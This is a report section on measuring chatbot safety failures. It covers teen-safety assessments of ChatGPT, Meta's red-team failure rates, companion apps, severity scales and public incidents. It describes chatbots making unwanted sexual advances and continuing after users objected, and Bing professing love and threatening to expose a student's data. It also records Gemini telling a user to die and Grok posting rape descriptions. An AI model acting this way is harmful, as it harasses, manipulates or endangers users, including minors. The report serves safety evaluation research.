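In the most detailed of these tests, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute examined ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, filters and instructions that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that also campaigns, and its head of AI programmes told the US Senate that AI chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to children (Torney, 2025). A good result from such a critic is therefore more persuasive than one from OpenAI.

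The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Testers used accounts registered to people aged 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account. Both before and after the launch, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, explained the limit and changed the subject. When a tester confessed to a crush, it replied that it could not be anyone's romantic partner.

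The Institute still rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk", but mainly because ChatGPT too often failed to refer teenagers in a mental health crisis for help. A reader who saw only the rating might wrongly assume that the chatbot had written erotica for 13-year-olds.

The perfect record on roleplay rests on a fairly small number of sexual prompts, because most of the 4,000 prompts concerned other subjects, such as mental health and homework. It also depends on what counted as romantic roleplay. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as though it were the tester's partner. The Institute reported such replies as a separate weakness, but a stricter grader could have counted them as breaking the rule against romantic roleplay.

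ChatGPT refused to act out a scene in which someone threatened to harm themselves with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence, as DeepSeek had done with sexual content. OpenAI's rule against roleplay for minors covers both violence and sex, so a model can evidently follow one part of a rule reliably while breaking another.

The larger gap concerns teenagers who sign up as adults. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced software that predicts a user's age from signals such as the topics and times of their chats. To test it, the Institute's staff used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts about puberty, homework and needing a lift from their parents. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved an account into the teen version.

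OpenAI's software also factors in how long an account has existed, so it might have identified the testers if they had continued for months. But a week is a long time for a product to treat someone as an adult after accepting that they are 13. The testers did not try sexual roleplay on these accounts, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT would have refused it there too.

OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment and supplied corrections. Its main published reply was that alerts to parents work only once the accounts have been linked for about three hours. The Institute acknowledges that it did not measure how well its graders agreed, and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The assessment also left out voice conversations.

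OpenAI's own tests for users under 18 cover six categories, including sexual content, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. Like the Challenging Prompts, these tests come largely from difficult real conversations and do not show how often failures occur. Neither the Institute nor OpenAI's card therefore reports how often ChatGPT sends sexual text to teenagers who use it normally, which is what a parent is most likely to ask.

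### Meta's red-team results in court

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta for failing to protect children on its platforms. The case made some of the company's internal test results public. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified as an expert witness, had read the documents Meta handed over. Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots, per its own*, quoting the news site Axios, gives the failure rates from a report dated 6 June 2025.

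| Category of test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy concluded that Meta's chatbots broke the company's own content policies almost two-thirds of the time. That applies only to the red team's attempts, and the published figures don't include the number of attempts or what the testers wrote. The rate for child sexual exploitation is more than 3,000 times the 0.02% that Meta had estimated for sexual replies to teenagers. Both rates could be right, because they count different things and different people wrote the prompts.

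Meta answered that, after seeing the results, it did not launch the product. If so, the tests caught the problem before release, as red-teaming is supposed to, and the rates come from a product the public never used. Meta had, however, offered AI Studio, which lets people build their own chatbots, to the public since July 2024. The rates are strong evidence that Meta knew in mid-2025 that one of its systems was bad at resisting such requests, but weak evidence of what its released chatbots were writing to children at the time.

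Another filing in the case alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved giving minors access to companion chatbots after safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

The jury found against Meta, according to *C4D and the Courts* from Cybersecurity for Democracy, the research group McCoy co-directs. The verdict was about misleading users and enabling child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms, and it does not establish how often a Meta chatbot produced sexual text. The lawsuit grew out of an investigation that used decoy accounts of children on Meta's social networks. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* describes claims about adults contacting children and illegal images.

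### Companion apps that make the first move

A companion chatbot plays a friend or partner over weeks or months. In the United States, more than 70% of teenagers have turned to chatbots for companionship and half use companions regularly, according to a 2025 Common Sense Media study cited by Fortune (2026). The usual worry with a general assistant is that it will comply with a sexual request, but a companion may also start flirting with a user who wanted someone to talk to.

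Users of Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, have often complained about unwanted sexual behaviour from the chatbot. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), searched 35,105 negative reviews in Google's app store and found 800 that described such behaviour. Reviewers wrote that the chatbot made advances they had not invited and continued after they told it to stop. A test made up of sexual requests would never find these failures, because they happen without such a request.

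The 800 reviews cannot be turned into a failure rate. They make up 2.3% of the negative reviews, but nobody can tell from a review how many conversations its writer had, or how many other users had the same experience and didn't report it. The users who receive the most crude messages may not be the ones who write reviews, since someone who gets one every day might simply delete the app. Some advances may also have followed a romantic setting that the user chose and later regretted. Lawsuits and complaints to regulators have the same problem. They are good evidence that a failure happens and of how it affects people, but a rise in their number may only mean that the app has become more popular or that the press has covered it.

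For a report published in September 2025, the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative recorded how long they tested Character.AI as well as what they found. Adults using accounts registered to children aged 13 to 17 talked to 50 of its characters for a total of 50 hours. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category, with 296, was grooming and sexual exploitation, which included characters presented as adults flirting with a supposed child. Character.AI said it could not comment on the design of the tests because the groups had not consulted it before publication.

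Failures per hour of testing is a valid rate but an unusual one, because it depends on how fast the tester types and whether a long scene counts as one interaction or ten. The testers also chose which of the millions of user-made characters to talk to. The results are good evidence that a teenager who looked for a sexual conversation in 2025 would have found one quickly, but they don't show what share of teenagers' conversations on the site turned sexual. In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month.

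A better test of unwanted advances would send a companion chatbot friendly, nonsexual messages over many turns and record whether and when it first makes the conversation sexual. The tester would then object and see whether the chatbot stops. Repeating this a few hundred times with each app would estimate how often users who never wanted sexual attention receive it. Reviews and provoked conversations cannot provide that rate.

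### Reports to the child-protection clearinghouse

US companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children through its CyberTipline. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The number of reports is not the number of times that ChatGPT produced such material.

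The reports mostly describe what users did. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company reports uploads as well as requests. If a user uploads an illegal image and asks for a description of it, OpenAI reports the user even if its software blocks the upload before the model replies. It also reports users whose requests the model refuses. OpenAI could therefore file thousands of reports even if its model never produced illegal content, and a better detector would raise the count while making the product safer.

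The count can also miss prohibited output. Some users try to get the model to write stories that put minors in sexual situations. OpenAI bans these users, but says it reports them when apparent abuse material is involved, so a story the model wrote might never be counted.

Outsiders can do little to check whether a model will produce sexual content involving children. OpenAI points out that US law forbids possessing or creating child sexual abuse material, even simulated, to red-team a model. The law on written stories is less clear, so independent testers should take legal advice before sending even a text prompt, and should decide beforehand what to do if the model produces the material.

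## Judging how severe the failures are

Suppose two chatbots each produce 50 toxic replies per 100,000. One chatbot's failures are mostly sarcastic remarks about the user's spelling, while the other's include threats. Both have the same failure rate because every failure counts equally, however severe it is. A developer could halve a chatbot's failure rate by removing sarcastic replies while leaving every threat in place.

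People who decide which failures to fix first are ranking harms, even if they don't write the ranking down. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, note that research on social media and its moderation has long contained such unstated priorities. A written scale at least lets other people dispute the ranking.

### Severity scales

A severity scale replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a few ordered levels. Google Cloud labels harm as negligible, low, medium or high. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. "High" needs a different definition for each topic, because what makes a sexual reply worse differs from what makes a threat worse. *BingoGuard*, by Yin, Laban and colleagues, therefore uses separate rubrics for 11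 harmful topics.

For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and the researchers sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with filters off. People then graded every prompt and reply as safe or as low, medium or high severity. Of the 141 harmful replies, 95 were low, 39 medium and 7 high. High-severity replies made up 5% of the failures, but with so few cases the true share on such prompts could be from about 2% to 10%. The annotators wrote prompts for every level of severity, so the spread in ordinary use may be quite different.

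People also graded the prompts, and 40 replies were rated worse than the prompts they answered. Of these, 32 followed a harmless prompt, and 29 of those 32 were low severity and 3 were medium. All seven high-severity replies answered prompts that were already harmful. Failures on harmless prompts may therefore be mostly mild, but the study used single messages and had too few cases to rule out rare, severe ones.

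Severity can also rise during a conversation. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes research in which ChatGPT took part in disputes, often starting with sarcasm and eventually producing insults, swear words and threats. A tester who grades only one reply from each conversation could miss the most severe one, so it is useful to record the highest severity reached and the turn when it occurred.

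Some scales combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses one that rates a reply as negligible if even the worst outcome would be minor, and as low if a moderate harm is possible but unlikely. Such a scale makes sense for dangerous instructions, which most readers will never follow. It suits insults less well, because a remark certain to slightly upset thousands of users still counts as negligible.

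Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with larger penalties for more severe violations, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Fewer of GPT-5's replies were unsafe, and the unsafe ones were generally milder. On a separate set of biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But more than half of the ChatGPT prompts concerned crime and other wrongdoing, and the researchers broke severity down by the user's intent rather than by subject, so the results don't show how severe the hateful or erotic failures were.

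Automated graders are much worse at judging the severity of replies than of prompts. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a detailed rubric and compared its labels with human labels. On prompts, it caught 92% of the harmful labels that people had assigned, and 82% of its flags were correct. On replies, it caught 48%, and only 23% of its flags were correct. It often labeled explanations and safety advice as harmful because they contained alarming words.

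A long scale doesn't guarantee fine distinctions. Wan and colleagues had one grader score replies from 0 to 10, but its scores clustered at the two ends, so it behaved much like a yes-or-no grader. The attackers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise also mostly chose 0 or 4 on their five-point scale, though they were rating how successful an attack was rather than how harmful. Ganguli and colleagues also asked them about harmfulness, but saw no clear pattern in the answers and did not report them.

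### Categories and human review

Separate categories are a simpler way to keep grave failures from being hidden in a total. OpenAI reports sexual content involving minors separately from other disallowed sexual content, so a reader can see whether the first rises while the second falls. But each category is defined by its subject and still covers a range of severity, which for harassment runs from a jeer to a death threat.

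People can judge how severe the failures are by reading a sample of them. Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers judge pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts, without showing them OpenAI's rules. GPT-5 produced half as many clearly unsafe replies as o3. The reviewers had a good record on knowledge work but weren't specialists in abuse. The prompts concerned illicit behaviour.

Such a review would be practical for the production rates of GPT-5.4. The rate for sexual content comes from about 770 flagged replies, which one person could read in about 26 hours at two minutes each. But the published rates are not broken down by severity, so it is unknown what share of the hateful or harassing replies that ChatGPT sends in ordinary use are severe.

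### Combining frequency and severity

A tester who wants one number can multiply each category's failure rate by the number of people exposed and by a severity weight, then add up the results:

Σ *r* × *n* × *s*

Here *r* is the number of failures per 100,000 turns, *n* is the average number of people who read each one, and *s* is the weight. A failure with a weight of 10 counts as much as ten failures with a weight of 1.

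Williams and colleagues measured 110.2 replies with disallowed sexual content per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and 12.3 with sexual content involving minors. Suppose that only the user reads each reply and that the tester gives the first category a weight of 1. The first category then scores 110.2, and the second scores 12.3 times the weight the tester chooses for it.

| Weight for content involving minors | Its score | Its share of the two categories' total |
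|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 10% |
| 2 | 24.6 | 18% |
| 9 | 110.7 | 50% |
| 15 | 184.5 | 63% |
| 100 | 1,230 | 92% |

Sexual content is about nine times as common as content involving minors, so content involving minors is the larger problem if each case is counted as more than about nine times as severe. Chance alone could put this threshold anywhere from about 7 to 11, and mistakes by the grader could move it further.

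The weight given to each kind of content can also change which model looks better. GPT-5 produced 69.4 replies with sexual content and 2.4 with sexual content involving minors per 100,000 turns, while GPT-5.1 produced 53.0 and 9.4. With equal weights, GPT-5.1 has the lower total, at 62.4 against 71.8. If content involving minors counts more than about 2.3 times as much, GPT-5 has the lower total.

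Severity weights can come from public opinion. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, each of whom considered 33 of 66 kinds of harmful post. For each kind, they stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and they rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

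The two methods gave very different weights. Americans considered images of child exploitation the worst kind of post and clickbait the mildest, but child exploitation scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait when people answered in money and only 1.88 times as high on the five-point scale. Reversing the order of GPT-5.4's two categories would take a ratio of about nine, so weights based on the American five-point ratings could never reverse it.

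Even the answers given in money probably wouldn't reverse that conclusion. In the United States, harms to children and other vulnerable groups had a median rank of 5.5 out of 66, and sexual content had a median of 32. On the curve that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the American answers, a harm at the first rank is only about 2.2 times as severe as one at the second. But the researchers capped the highest 5% of answers, which lowers the weights for the worst harms, and people were imagining posts on Facebook rather than a chatbot's replies. Countries' rankings of content that sexualises minors also differed by up to 45 places. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating public perceptions as the standard for policy, and many people would find a weight of two for content that sexualises minors far too low.

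Weights matter just as much within a category. The next table applies two sets of weights to the 141 harmful replies in the Microsoft study.

| Severity | Replies | Share of score with weights 1, 2 and 3 | Share of score with weights 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 49% | 8% |
| Medium | 39 | 40% | 33% |
| High | 7 | 11% | 59% |

With the steeper weights, seven replies make up most of the score, so the score would change noticeably if one grader changed their rating of a single reply.

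The number of readers is harder still to estimate, because no developer can observe every reply that users copy elsewhere. GPT-5.4 produced 39.0 hateful replies per 100,000 turns. If users posted 1% of them publicly and each post had 1,000 readers, the average reply would have 11 readers, including the user. With a weight of 1, hate would then score 429, nearly four times as much as sexual content.

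A weighted sum also implies that failures can offset each other. With a weight of nine, one more story that sexualises a child would be offset if the model wrote nine fewer explicit stories about adults. Many people would reject that trade at any weight. The sum is still useful for showing which conclusions hold across a wide range of weights, but developers should publish the rate for each category and set a firm limit for the most serious ones.

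### Effects on readers

Severity weights should ideally reflect how the text affects people. Few experiments measure the effects of machine-written abuse, and most of those use mild rudeness.

Ludlage's bachelor's thesis, *Does it matter who is rude?* (2026), randomly assigned 104 people to a four-minute chat with a polite or rude partner. Half expected a chatbot and half expected a person, but everyone chatted with GPT-5-mini. Afterwards they rated their emotions and described how the conversation had felt. People in the rude chats reported more irritation and anger, and believing their partner was human made no significant difference.

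This is fairly good evidence that rudeness from a chatbot can hurt, since the participants were assigned at random. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot's rudeness hurts as much as a person's. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and some participants may have guessed that their "human" partner was a chatbot. The instructions also forbade slurs, threats and hateful content, so we can't use the results to weight any of those.

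Other research suggests that people do make allowances for machines. *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014) concludes that people can take such a system seriously and still excuse its rudeness or unfairness. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (2025) reports that emotional reactions to an error depend on whether a human or an AI made it. Neither study directly contradicts Ludlage, because the first used a much older kind of chatbot and the second concerned mistakes rather than abuse.

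An insult seems to have some effect even without a speaker. PsyPost's *Scientists have found evidence that verbal insults trigger a mini slap* describes a laboratory study in which people read insults while researchers recorded their brain activity. The insults grabbed attention automatically, even after many repetitions. A chatbot's insult probably does too, but attention is not the same as distress, and the researchers acknowledge that insults lose emotional force when nobody is really addressing the reader.

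Findings about abuse by people apply better to language models when the harm comes from reading the words than when it comes from fear of the person who wrote them. Threats are a difficult case because a frightened or confused user may not be sure that a chatbot can't carry them out. A threat to publish private information is also more believable from software that has the information. The evidence about abuse by people is incomplete too. *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance* notes that most studies of online abuse examine rude tone rather than harmful content, and that the effects of abuse on targets and bystanders remain poorly understood.

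Many people are also rude to chatbots first. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) reports that in earlier studies, verbal abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of what people said to artificial agents. A user who has been trading insults with a chatbot will probably mind the next one less than a user who asked for help with an essay. Experiments should therefore vary what the user did beforehand as well as what the chatbot writes.

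### The worst public incidents

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and it soon posted racist and sexist abuse and praise for Hitler, some of which it had not been told to repeat. Microsoft shut Tay down after about 16 hours and apologised, blaming a coordinated attack. By then Tay had posted about 95,000 messages, which anyone on Twitter could read. There is no reliable count of how many people read them or how many were abusive. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics and religion.

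In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of users. The chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It compared a reporter to Hitler and threatened to expose a student's personal information. Only one user saw each exchange at first, but the press then showed it to a huge audience. Microsoft found that long conversations could confuse the chatbot and limited them to five turns, though it later relaxed this limit. It disclosed that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The worst behaviour may have been very rare per conversation, but Microsoft did not publish a rate.

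In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework help about the problems of ageing when it produced a message calling him a burden on society and asking him to die. Only he and his sister are known to have seen the message before they made it public. He told CBS News that it had frightened him for more than a day. Google called the reply nonsensical, agreed that it broke the company's rules and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. On most scales this would be a severe failure, because the message was personal, urged self-harm and came without provocation. The case also shows that unprompted failures can be severe.

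Grok's posts in July 2025, which included graphic descriptions of raping a named man, are probably the most serious public case of toxic text since then. They described violence against a real person where anyone could read it, though how many people did is unknown.

Like the app store complaints about Replika, such incidents show how bad a failure can be but not how often it happens. Journalists choose the most striking cases, and nobody knows how many others go unreported. A single news story could represent just one message if every recipient goes public, or about 1,000 similar messages if only one recipient in 1,000 does.

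Incident databases have the same weakness. The MIT tracker rates individual reported incidents, so its ratings miss harms that build up over many small events. One incident can also appear in several categories, so adding up the category counts overstates the number of incidents.

A developer can learn more by running the conversation again. Google could have Gemini write the last reply to the student's homework conversation 100,000 times, using the same version and settings, and count the abusive replies. That would show whether the message was a one-in-ten or one-in-a-million result for that conversation. Google would still need a sample of ordinary traffic to estimate how often other users receive something similar.
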